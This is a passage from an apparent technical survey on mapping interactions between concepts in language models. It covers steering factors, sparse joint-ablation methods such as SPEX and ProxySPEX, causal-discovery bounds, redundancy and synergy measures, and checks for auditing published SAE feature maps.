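Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Capacity was concentrated in few directions. Their effective number was typically 23 to 47, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions, as measured by the participation ratio, which Ong and colleagues also used for their matrix. Responsiveness also limited steering in practice. While the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens that were already among the 2.5% most likely.

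Alignment varied most between contexts. In most of the models, the best directions for promoting the same concept in different contexts had cosines below 0.2 with one another. A direction calculated in one context kept only 10 to 40% of its alignment in another, and less in early layers.

They then steered with difference-of-means directions in 16,000 passages of ordinary text and compared cases where each factor was high with cases where it was low. The effect was 84% smaller when capacity was low and 95% smaller when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, steering could suppress the concept it was meant to promote. Because these comparisons group existing cases instead of changing one factor at a time, the percentages may partly reflect other differences between the contexts.

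The result also explains why probes often make poor steering directions. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the directions with high capacity, steering scores improved by 17 to 118%, depending on the model, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The dependence on context is a bigger problem for a map, because an entry averaged over contexts can be near zero even when one concept raises another in some contexts and lowers it in others.

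### Which edges still need an intervention

| Estimate | Can stand in for an intervention when | Cannot replace one for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × change | ranking many small changes by their effect on one readout | large doses, levelled-off responses, interactions |
| Edge in an attribution graph | tracing direct effects between active features on one prompt | effects through attention patterns, suppressed features |
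| Weight × co-activation | choosing likely direct connections over many texts | suppression, indirect effects |
| Three-factor product | finding contexts where a small steering dose will act on the next token | strong steering, concepts in judged text |

Estimates of direct effects are especially risky as substitutes for total effects. *reward-lens* (2026) compared the two in a reward model, a network that scores answers. In one example, the last three MLPs made the largest direct contributions to the score but had almost no effect when patched. The first layer's MLP had by far the largest patching effect because everything after it depended on its output.

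A near-zero estimate also needs checking before it enters a map as "no effect", because saturation, cancellation and redundancy can all produce one. Kramár and colleagues checked the low-ranked components by patching them in random groups instead of one at a time, then comparing the groups that contained each component with those that didn't. This gave an upper limit on the largest effect the ranking was likely to have missed, provided the effects within a group roughly add.

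## Intervening on many concepts at once and solving for the interactions

Attribution patching adds up single effects, so it can't find interactions, and testing every pair separately takes too many runs. Researchers can instead remove a random subset of concepts in each run, record the score, and look for the few effects and interactions that together explain all the scores. This works only if most possible interactions are close to zero.

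### Finding one pair among six concepts

Suppose a researcher is studying six concepts, A to F, in a model that scores 10 on a prompt. The score falls to 4 only if B and E are both removed, because either one is enough to keep it at 10. The researcher doesn't know this, but she assumes that just one concept or group of concepts lowers the score when removed, which leaves 63 possibilities. In each run, she tosses a coin for each concept to decide whether to remove it.

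| Run | Removed | Score | Groups still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, D, F | 10 | 56 |
| 2 | A, B, E, F | 4 | 14 |
| 3 | A, E | 10 | 11 |
| 4 | B, D, F | 10 | 9 |
| 5 | B, C, E | 4 | 1 |

A score of 10 rules out every group that lies entirely within the removed set, and a score of 4 rules out every group with a concept outside that set. After five runs, the only group left is B and E together. Counting the intact run, this takes six runs, compared with 22 for testing all single concepts and pairs and 64 for testing every subset.

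Real scores contain noise and several effects at once, so instead of eliminating candidates, the researcher fits a formula like the one Ma and colleagues used, with coefficients for single concepts, pairs and larger groups. If there are more coefficients than runs, many different formulas fit the data equally well. The lasso, a standard statistical method, picks one with few terms by minimising

sum of squared errors + λ × (sum of the sizes of the coefficients).

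The penalty pushes most coefficients to zero, as the similar penalty in an SAE's training does for features.

Random subsets are efficient because every run provides information about every pair. For B and E, the researcher can sort the runs into four groups (both removed, only B removed, only E removed, or neither removed) and calculate the average interaction from the four mean scores. She can sort the same runs for any other pair. With 96 components there are 4,560 pairs, and for each pair, 5,000 random subsets put about 1,250 runs into each of the four groups. Testing each pair separately would take nearly as many runs and measure each joint removal only once. But the other 94 components also vary within each group, which adds noise. The result is also an average over their states instead of the interaction in the intact model.

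### SPEX: subsets designed like an error-correcting code

With many inputs, there are too many candidate interactions to list. A text of 1,000 words has about 8 × 10¹² groups of five words, and the lasso needs a coefficient for each. Kang and colleagues avoid listing them by choosing the subsets so that they can decode the important interactions from the scores, much as a receiver recovers a message from a noisy signal.

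They write the score as a sum of signed terms. Let s be +1 for an input that is present and −1 for one that is missing. The example above becomes

score = 8.5 + 1.5 s_B + 1.5 s_E − 1.5 s_B s_E.

Now suppose a researcher switches input B in every run, so that it is present where it was missing and missing where it was present. Each term that contains B changes sign, and the other terms stay the same. SPEX uses these sign changes to identify the terms:

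1. Run the model on 256 subsets, chosen so that the scores can be combined into 256 sums, with each term falling into exactly one sum. If few terms are large, most sums contain at most one large term.
2. Repeat the 256 runs with various groups of inputs switched. A sum changes sign if its large term contains an odd number of the switched inputs, so the pattern of changes identifies the term's members.
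3. Subtract each identified term from the data. This may leave only one large term in a sum that had two, so the decoding can continue.

Switching the inputs one at a time would take 1,000 repeats for 1,000 inputs. Switching them in groups chosen with the BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications, takes about 5 × log₂ n repeats to identify terms with up to five of the n inputs. Terms with fewer than five inputs can still be identified when some of the signs are wrong. Kang and colleagues sort the terms into sums in three different ways, so the total is about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n runs. The table compares this total with the number of pairs and triples.

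| Inputs | Runs for SPEX | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 21,504 | 630 | 7,140 |
| 215 | 31,488 | 23,005 | 1.6 million |
| 1,992 | 43,008 | 2.0 million | 1.3 billion |

For 36 inputs, testing every pair and triple would take fewer runs than SPEX. But SPEX needs only twice as many runs for 1,992 inputs as it does for 36.

The longest texts in the experiments were film reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, which a small model, DistilBERT, classified as positive or negative. The formulas found by SPEX, which had only 82 terms on average, explained 71% of the variance in the score on new random subsets of the words, compared with 59% for the best methods that rate words separately. For reviews of 8 to 15 words, the figures were 100% and 84%. When a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered questions about passages of 512 to 1,023 words, SPEX explained 55% of the variance and the best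 separate ratings explained 48%. Accounting for interactions therefore explains more of the variance, but on long texts a few dozen terms still leave much of the model's behaviour unexplained.

In one example with 128 sentences, and so 341,376 possible triples, the strongest triple consisted of the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. All these results concern parts of the input (words, sentences and image patches), not concepts inside the model.

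### ProxySPEX: fitting a substitute model first

Tens of thousands of runs are still too many for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number by using a pattern in the interactions. If a triple had one of the largest coefficients, the pairs within it usually did too. For each of the largest terms, they checked what share of the groups formed by removing one member were also among the largest. This share averaged above 80% in 20 examples each of sentiment analysis and image captioning.

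Some of this pattern follows from the mathematics. In the signed formula above, a pure OR of B and E has single terms as large as its pair term. Any AND or OR of several inputs also has nonzero terms for every smaller group of those inputs.

Butler and colleagues remove random subsets of inputs, record the scores and train gradient-boosted trees to predict them. These are small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. A tree might split first on whether "never" is present and then, only if it is, on whether "fails" is. Such a path captures an interaction between the two words, which is easiest to detect this way if the words also have separate effects. The researchers then calculate the trees' signed terms exactly, without running the language model again, and keep the largest. About 200 terms were enough to match the full set.

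ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX for equally accurate formulas. Butler and colleagues put SPEX at about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs, so ProxySPEX would need roughly 2,000. It was only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for a larger image-and-text model, partly because the trees also take time to fit. The method did worse on artificial data with ten isolated groups of five inputs, where no smaller groups helped identify the large ones.

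#### Attention heads as the inputs

Butler and colleagues also applied the method inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They chose three groups of three neighbouring layers, one early, one middle and one late, with 96 attention heads in each group. For each group, they tested 5,000 random subsets of the heads, setting each subset to zero and measuring the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. At 1.7 seconds per subset, each group took about two and a half hours on one GPU.

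They then used the fitted formulas to choose which heads to keep. At every level of pruning they tested, models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate on the remaining 111 questions than models pruned with a lasso formula without interactions, or with the best of 5,000 random choices. With 111 questions, though, a single accuracy figure has a margin of error of up to about 9 percentage points. In the fitted formulas, within-layer interactions also accounted for more of the variation in the late layers than in the early ones.

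Neither study tested SAE features, although Ma and colleagues used random subsets of 16 features to test additivity. Butler's largest samples for text had 8 × n × log₂ n runs, a rule of thumb based on related theory. For 100 active features, that is about 5,300 runs, slightly more than testing every single feature and pair directly, so the benefit would be better averages and the ability to find larger groups. For 1,000 features, it is about 80,000 runs, compared with 499,500 pairs.

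### How few experiments can identify every link

Statisticians had studied experiments on many variables at once long before language models. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, asked how many experiments it takes to find out which of N variables directly affect which others. If each experiment can randomise any number of variables independently, log₂ N + 1 experiments are enough, and in the worst case that many are necessary. (When log₂ N isn't a whole number, it is rounded down.)

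If each experiment can randomise only one variable, finding the causal relations among N variables takes N − 1 experiments in the worst case, for N greater than two. The same three researchers proved this in *N − 1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* (2004, published as a book chapter in 2006). They also proved that using earlier results to choose each experiment can't reduce this worst-case number.

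| Variables | One randomised at a time | Many randomised at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 67 | 66 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 10 |
| 33,554,432 | 33,554,431 | 26 |

Binary numbers show why so few experiments are enough. Suppose eight concepts are labelled from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises the concepts whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and the third those whose third digit is 1. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, some experiment randomises one concept and leaves the other free to respond, which shows whether the first affects the second. But randomising a concept cuts it off from its own causes, and all three experiments randomise concept 111. To learn what affects that concept, the researcher adds a fourth experiment that randomises nothing and only observes.

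#### Why 26 experiments can't map a large dictionary

In this theory, an experiment is a whole data set, not a single run, and it is large enough to establish exactly which variables are independent of which others, including when any set of other variables is held constant. The N − 1 proof explicitly excludes weak links and insufficient data. Eberhardt and colleagues also assume that no unmeasured variable affects two measured variables and that there are no feedback loops or biased samples.

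In theory, these assumptions would make interventions unnecessary in a language model, because observation alone would reveal which variables are linked and the order of the layers would give the direction of each link. This is unreliable in practice, because an SAE leaves part of the activation unexplained, which makes unmeasured common causes likely, and nobody can test independence exactly for millions of features.

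Self-repair violates another assumption, called faithfulness, which rules out effects that exactly cancel. If another component cancels A's direct effect on B, randomising A leaves B unchanged, and a search that assumes faithfulness would miss the direct link between them. Such a cancellation would be a coincidence in many systems, but components of language models regularly compensate for one another.

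Even with perfect data, the resulting graph would show which variables directly affect which, but not how strongly or how the effects interact. In this theory, A directly affects B if changing A changes B for at least one setting of the other variables. If B depends on A and C, the graph has the same two arrows whether their effects add, either is enough, or both are necessary. So the low bound doesn't apply to a table of cross-effects or a map of interactions.

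### When joint designs fail

#### Many small interactions

Sparse methods assume that a few terms explain most of the variation. If all 4,950 pairs of 100 features interact slightly, a formula with single and pair terms has 5,051 coefficients, including the constant. Estimating them without further assumptions takes at least 5,051 runs. The lasso would still return a short list of terms, but it would be misleading. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when the interactions aren't sparse.

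Interactions between features were very common in one model of cells. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports ablating eight triples of features and measuring 5,000 responses in other features. The joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects in 94.1% of cases, about equal in 5.8%, and larger in 0.14%. The paper concludes that the model has no higher-order gates that need several pathway features at once, but eight triples are too few to show that. Most of the triples also came from a single biological pathway, where overlap is likely. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that most concepts in a language model act independently.

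#### Large removals

If a coin toss decides each removal, a prompt with 100 active features loses between 40 and 60 of them in about 95% of runs. The fitted formula then describes a badly damaged model and may be wrong about the intact one. In the attention-head experiment, Butler and colleagues compensated for missing heads by enlarging the output of the remaining ones, doubling it if half the heads in a layer were missing. This keeps the total closer to its usual size, but each remaining head then contributes twice as much as normal.

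Removing fewer features keeps the model closer to normal but provides less information about interactions. If each feature has a 10% chance of removal, both members of a pair are removed in about 50 of 5,000 runs, compared with 1,250 at a 50% chance. All three members of a triple are removed in only about 5.

The theory of causal links has a similar trade-off. If an experiment can randomise at most k of N variables, and k is less than half of N, the worst case requires

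(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log₂ k experiments.

For 1,024 variables, with interventions on at most 16 at a time, this is 63 + 128 = 191 experiments, compared with 11 without the limit and 1,023 when intervening on one variable at a time. So even small joint interventions can save many experiments.

#### Interactions that depend on the scale

Whether two concepts interact can depend on how the researcher expresses the score. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) demonstrates this with a model whose logit is β(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), where each x is 1 if a concept is present and 0 if it is missing. With β = 4, the values are:

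| Concepts present | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −6 | 0.00 |
| One | −2 | 0.12 |
| Both | 2 | 0.88 |

The interaction is 2 + 2 + 2 − 6 = 0 in logits but 0.88 − 0.12 − 0.12 + 0.00 = 0.64 in probabilities. Because the same model is additive in logits and close to an AND in probabilities, a map needs to specify the scale of any interaction it includes. A researcher may also find fewer interactions by fitting logits rather than probabilities, although Ma and colleagues found some in logits too.

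#### One number for redundancy and synergy

Most interaction scores assign each pair of concepts one signed number, which researchers read as synergy (the concepts achieve more together than separately) or redundancy (they overlap). *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) shows that such scores fail when the answer is 1 if an odd number of three inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. No single input or pair helps to predict the answer, but all three together determine it. Some standard scores are zero for every pair and miss the three-way interaction. Others spread its effect over the pairs, giving each +¼ or −¼, as if each pair interacted on its own.

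Aghilar and colleagues accept that their proof covers this example but not every system. The problem in the example comes from stopping at pairs, not from removing many inputs at once. SPEX's signed formula represents the relation as a single term with three inputs. ProxySPEX is more likely to miss this term because there are no single-input or pair terms to guide its trees to it.

Averaging can also hide interactions. If two concepts are redundant when a third is present and synergistic when it is missing, their average interaction may be zero. Aghilar and colleagues therefore measure how much a concept reduces the model's error in every combination of the others. They record its smallest gain, its largest gain and its gain when added alone:

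- unique contribution = smallest gain
- redundancy = gain alone − smallest gain
- synergy = largest gain − gain alone.

If a concept reduces the error by 0.3 alone, by 0.1 in the least favourable combination and by 0.8 in the most favourable one, its unique contribution is 0.1, its redundancy is 0.2 (0.3 − 0.1) and its synergy is 0.5 (0.8 − 0.3). For a pair of concepts, the strongest synergy and the strongest redundancy are recorded separately so that they can't cancel each other out.

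They tested this on all 1,024 subsets of ten GPT-2 heads that take part in the naming task. An induction head combined with heads that stop the model from repeating the wrong name had an average synergy of 0.383 and almost no redundancy. The induction head and a head that detects duplicate names had a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy. Pairs of name movers averaged 0.272 for synergy and 0.165 for redundancy, which doesn't fit the paper's description of heads with the same role as mainly redundant. One name mover, L9H6, had a gain of 0.153 alone but made the result worse by 1.214 in its least favourable combination.

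This approach again requires exponentially many tests, because finding the smallest and largest gains with certainty means testing every combination. Ten heads have 1,024 subsets, and the full circuit of 26 heads has 67 million. If researchers test only a sample, they may miss the combination with the smallest gain and overestimate the unique contribution. Noise also widens the gap between the smallest and largest measured gains, which can make a concept look both redundant and synergistic when it is neither.

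## Judging a finished map

Readers can test whether to trust a finished map without rebuilding it. With a modest number of new experiments, they can check whether the features do what their names suggest, whether the relations hold on other texts and in another SAE, and whether the map predicts the effects of new joint interventions. They also need to know whether anyone tested the relations that the map leaves out.

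### Does each feature do what its label says?

Researchers sometimes label an SAE feature because its direction is close to a direction they already have for a concept, such as a difference of means. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested whether such a match is enough to justify the label, using a toy model whose true features are known. The model compressed 32 artificial features into 8 numbers and learned to represent 22 of them. Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on these numbers and matched each of the 22 true features to the SAE feature with the most similar direction, ignoring the sign of the cosine. Bal then created 500 inputs containing only the true feature, checked whether the matched SAE feature became active, and ablated it.

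In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched features were inert, meaning they never became active, so ablating them changed nothing. In a deliberately degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 were inert. Only one of these 17 met the usual standard for a match, a cosine of at least 0.90, although the paper's abstract describes all 17 as meeting it. When Bal retrained both SAEs with stricter control of randomness, 18 matches in the degraded SAE met the standard, and 3 of those were inert. The well-trained SAE again had 2 inert matches out of 22.

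Those 2 had cosines above 0.999. The toy model had stored pairs of true features as near-exact opposites, like (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the SAE had learned one direction for each pair. An SAE activation can't be negative, so the SAE feature responded to only one member of the pair, although the unsigned cosine matched it to both. Steering still worked, since pushing one of these directions backwards raised the opposite feature about 310 times as much as it moved the others on average. A feature can therefore fail as a readout and still work for steering, so each use needs its own test if a map relies on both.

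These shares come from a tiny artificial model and don't show how common inert features are in large ones. Bal also tried 83 concepts on an SAE for GPT-2 small, lowering the standard for a match to a cosine of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match, which is too few to estimate a rate. One of the seven matched features was inert.

The check that takes the least compute is to run texts that contain the concept and see whether the feature activates, which requires no intervention. Ablation then tests whether the effect is specific. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) sets three conditions for features meant to detect grammatical errors. Ablating them must change the model's response to ungrammatical sentences, leave its response to grammatical ones stable, and affect the ungrammatical ones more. The study also ablates random sets of features of the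 same size for comparison.

The measured effect of one direction on another can still be correct when one of them is mislabeled, but the map then doesn't show a relation between the two concepts it names.

### Does a relation hold on other texts?

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* measures how much a feature's effect varies between texts. The researchers ablated the same feature on up to 64 texts and recorded the change in every token's logit. They then computed the cosine between the logit changes for each pair of texts and averaged the results. A score near 1 means that the ablation has nearly the same pattern of effects on all the texts. If the logit changes on three texts are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the cosines are 1, −1 and −1, and the score is −1/3.

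Constant effects were rare in Gemma-2-2B. Across three types of SAE, 10,632 features were selected for facts about which country a city is in, and only 25 of them had a constant effect. Depending on the SAE, 14% to 36% of these city features had effects that varied along a few directions. Among 239 features selected for copying, following rules or translating, only three had a constant effect. This is unsurprising for copying, since a feature that helps copy "apple" in one text and "car" in another has to make different words more likely in each.

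Requiring the same effect on the whole vocabulary is a strict standard. An edge in a map usually concerns one readout, which may respond the same way even if the effects on other words differ, so the result doesn't show that almost all edges are unstable. It is still a good reason to measure each edge on several kinds of text. Eight kinds are enough for a simple check of the sign. If the sign were random, all eight would agree 2 times in 256, or 0.8% of the time, so about two of 300 unreliable edges would pass by luck.

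An effect can also differ between texts because the size of the intervention differs. Ablating a feature when its activation is 6 changes the model's internal state three times as much as ablating it at 2. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) recommends recording the size of each change actually made, because directions of equal length don't guarantee equal changes. This check found an imbalance in the one result that had passed the study's other controls. The study also separates the effect of patching in any activation at all from the effect specific to the activation used.

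### Does it survive a new dictionary?

Training an SAE again from a different random seed gives a different set of features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matching features from two such SAEs do the same thing. The tests used DINOv2 and SigLIP, which process images instead of language. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, paired their features by direction, ablated each member of a pair separately, and compared the changes in the output:

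error = ‖second change − first change‖² / ‖first change‖².

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. If the first ablation changes the output by (4, 0) and the second by (3, 1), the error is (1 + 1) / 16 = 0.125, so the pair passes.

Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the setting. None passed when Li matched features to SAEs with random directions. Pairs needed similar directions to pass, but similar directions were not sufficient. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 512 pairs had directions that matched well for both detecting and writing the feature, and 208 of them still failed. Replacing the single match with a fitted combination of features from the other SAE only raised the number of passes in that setting from 304 to 345 out of 2,560. Most failures were therefore not simply due to the other SAE splitting a feature into several.

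Delisle and Tan (2026) studied ten language models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* and found that the features that seem most important can be the least reproducible. They counted a feature as recurring if another SAE had a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. This test is easier to pass than Li's because it doesn't compare the features' effects.

| Features | Test | Share that agree |
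|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | same effect | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | same effect | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller SAE | same effect | 70% |
| Five language models, whole dictionary | similar direction | 47–63% |
| Same five models, 50 most important features | similar direction | 5–11% |

The cause is massive activations, a few extremely large values that occur mainly on certain tokens. They can put up to 99.9% of the variance at a middle layer along a single direction. An SAE can reconstruct that direction from many different sets of features, as long as the features' components in other directions cancel. For example, features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an activation of 5, add up to (6, 0). Ablating the first leaves (3, −4), so the second coordinate is −4 instead of 0. The model's predictions then get much worse, which makes the feature look important.

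This matters for maps because researchers often choose features by how much damage ablating them does. The two Gemma models were exceptions: 87% and 92% of their top 50 features recurred, probably because their dominant direction carries less of the variance. For the affected models, Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards, which raised the share of the top 50 that recurred to between 73% and 99.5%. With an existing SAE, researchers can instead exclude from the ranking any features that overlap with this direction. Doing so excluded less than 4% of features and raised the share to between 77.5% and 96%.

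Features chosen with the corrected rankings also worked better for changing whether "is" or "are" was more likely in each model's output. Success rose from 0% to 9% in GPT-2, 32% in Pythia-1.4B and 4% in Qwen-2.5-7B when the researchers left out the overlapping features. But neither correction makes the whole dictionary stable, since 32 to 56% of all features still failed to recur.

Massive activations also inflate the reconstruction scores that researchers quote to support an SAE. One set of SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

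Changing the type of SAE can matter as much as changing the seed. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated features that respond to a single word. In the GemmaScope and BatchTopK families of SAEs, the model generally needed these features to predict the word. In the LlamaScope family, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank after ablation 96 to 98% of the time. Cho and colleagues suspect the training recipe causes the difference. An auditor who switches to another family should therefore repeat the ablations, not just match the feature names.

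### Does the map predict new joint interventions?

A map may fit the experiments it was built from and still fail on new ones. Its makers can check for this by setting aside some joint interventions at random before they analyse the rest. If they set none aside, an auditor can write down what the map predicts and how large an error would count as a failure, then run new joint interventions.

The predicted joint effect of a group of concepts is the sum of their single effects and pair interactions in the map. The map's error is the difference between this sum and the measured joint effect.

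Single-feature effects should be compared with a joint effect only when they were measured on comparable prompts. Each of Munigety's name features mattered almost only on prompts containing its name, and ablating fifteen together lowered the correct name's average lead by 0.38 logits, far less than fifteen times the effect of ablating one.

A map can also predict well without its interactions contributing anything. The additive formulas that Ma and colleagues fitted already ranked new combinations of active features almost perfectly. The auditor should therefore measure how much the interactions improve the prediction:

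improvement = 1 − (squared error of the map / squared error of adding the single effects).

A value of 0 means that the interactions don't help, and a negative value means that they make the predictions worse.

Further measurements help to separate the possible causes of a poor prediction. If the auditor calculates the prediction separately on two halves of the prompts, random error usually differs between the halves, while a mistake in the map appears in both. If remeasuring the pair interactions on the new prompts removes most of the error, the interactions depend on context. Any error that remains suggests interactions among three or more concepts. The auditor should also try other features that move the activations equally far, as the steering-grid study did.

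### Were the absent relations tested?

An empty cell in a map may mean that researchers tested the pair of concepts and found no effect, or that a screen excluded the pair before testing. Even when researchers measure no effect, later components in the model may have compensated for one and masked it.

A screen can be highly accurate overall and still miss many relations. Li tried to predict from directions alone which pairs would pass the ablation test. At layer 6 of DINOv2, the rule was wrong for only 57 of 2,560 pairs, or about 2%. But 53 of those errors were pairs that passed the test, so the rule missed 17% of the 304 passing pairs. Accuracy was high mainly because most pairs fail and are easy to reject. The share of real relations that the screen found is a better measure, and an auditor can estimate it from a sample of rejected pairs, as for co-activation screens.

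For tested pairs, the margin of error matters more than whether the result was significant. If effects smaller than 0.10 in either direction are too small to matter, a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.07 supports calling the relation absent. A result with an interval from −0.20 to 0.24 is also not significant, but the interval is too wide to show whether there is an effect large enough to matter.

### An audit of 200 features

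A hypothetical map covers 200 SAE features at one layer, which form 19,900 pairs. Its makers selected 1,000 pairs by co-activation, ablated them, and reported 300 interactions in how strongly the model refuses requests, as scored by a judge. They did not test the other 18,900 pairs.

An auditor can generate about 50,000 texts, which take 35 GPU-hours at 2.5 seconds each, not counting the judge. Testing every missing pair on 40 prompts would take 756,000 texts and 525 GPU-hours. She writes 40 prompts, five of each of eight kinds, and first ablates each feature alone on all 40, because the later checks reuse these single-feature effects.

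| Check | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels: 20 texts per feature, each with and without an intervention | 8,000 | 170 of 200 pass |
| Intact runs and single ablations | 8,040 | used in the checks below |
| 100 reported interactions on the new prompts | 4,000 | 58 keep their sign in all eight kinds |
| Matches of 100 features in a second SAE | 4,000 | 45 have nearly the same effect |
| 50 triples and the three pairs in each | 8,000 | the map removes 25% of the additive error |
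| 450 random untested pairs | 18,000 | 9 interact |

The largest share of the budget goes to untested pairs because they make up 95% of all pairs. The nine interactions found among them suggest that the screen missed about 380 in total, more than the 300 on the map. This estimate is rough, but it shows that an empty cell is not evidence that two concepts are independent.

The 30 features with wrong labels take part in 84 of the reported interactions. The auditor keeps these interactions but removes the concept names. Other interactions changed sign or disappeared on some kinds of text, and for these she notes the contexts in which they held. More than half of the sampled features had no equivalent in the second SAE, so she describes the result as a map of this SAE's features, not of the model's concepts in general.

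She chose triples whose pairs the makers had all tested. Adding the single effects gave an average squared error of 0.20. Including the map's pair interactions lowered the error to 0.15, and using pair interactions measured on her own prompts instead lowered it to 0.06. Most of the map's error therefore came from interactions that changed with the prompts, and relatively little from missing triples. She can use the map to choose relations to test on her own prompts, but she shouldn't rely on its numbers to predict the effect of combined interventions.

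### What a published map should state

Incomplete reporting can make even good studies impossible to compare. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third found that both were partly right but not comparable, because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues recommend testing claims on held-out data and null baselines, and reporting negative cases as well as favourable ones. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should also disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. For a concept map, readers need at least the following:

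- Contexts: the kinds of prompt, the number of each, and the relations that hold only on some of them.
- Doses: the type of intervention and the size of the changes it actually made.
- Readouts: the quantity measured, its scale and, if a model judged the texts, how well it agreed with people.
- Controls: the random and matched interventions, with their results.
- Features: the SAE and its training seed, the rule for selecting features, and the share that recur in another SAE.
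- Untested pairs: their number, the screen that excluded them, and an estimate of how many relations it missed.
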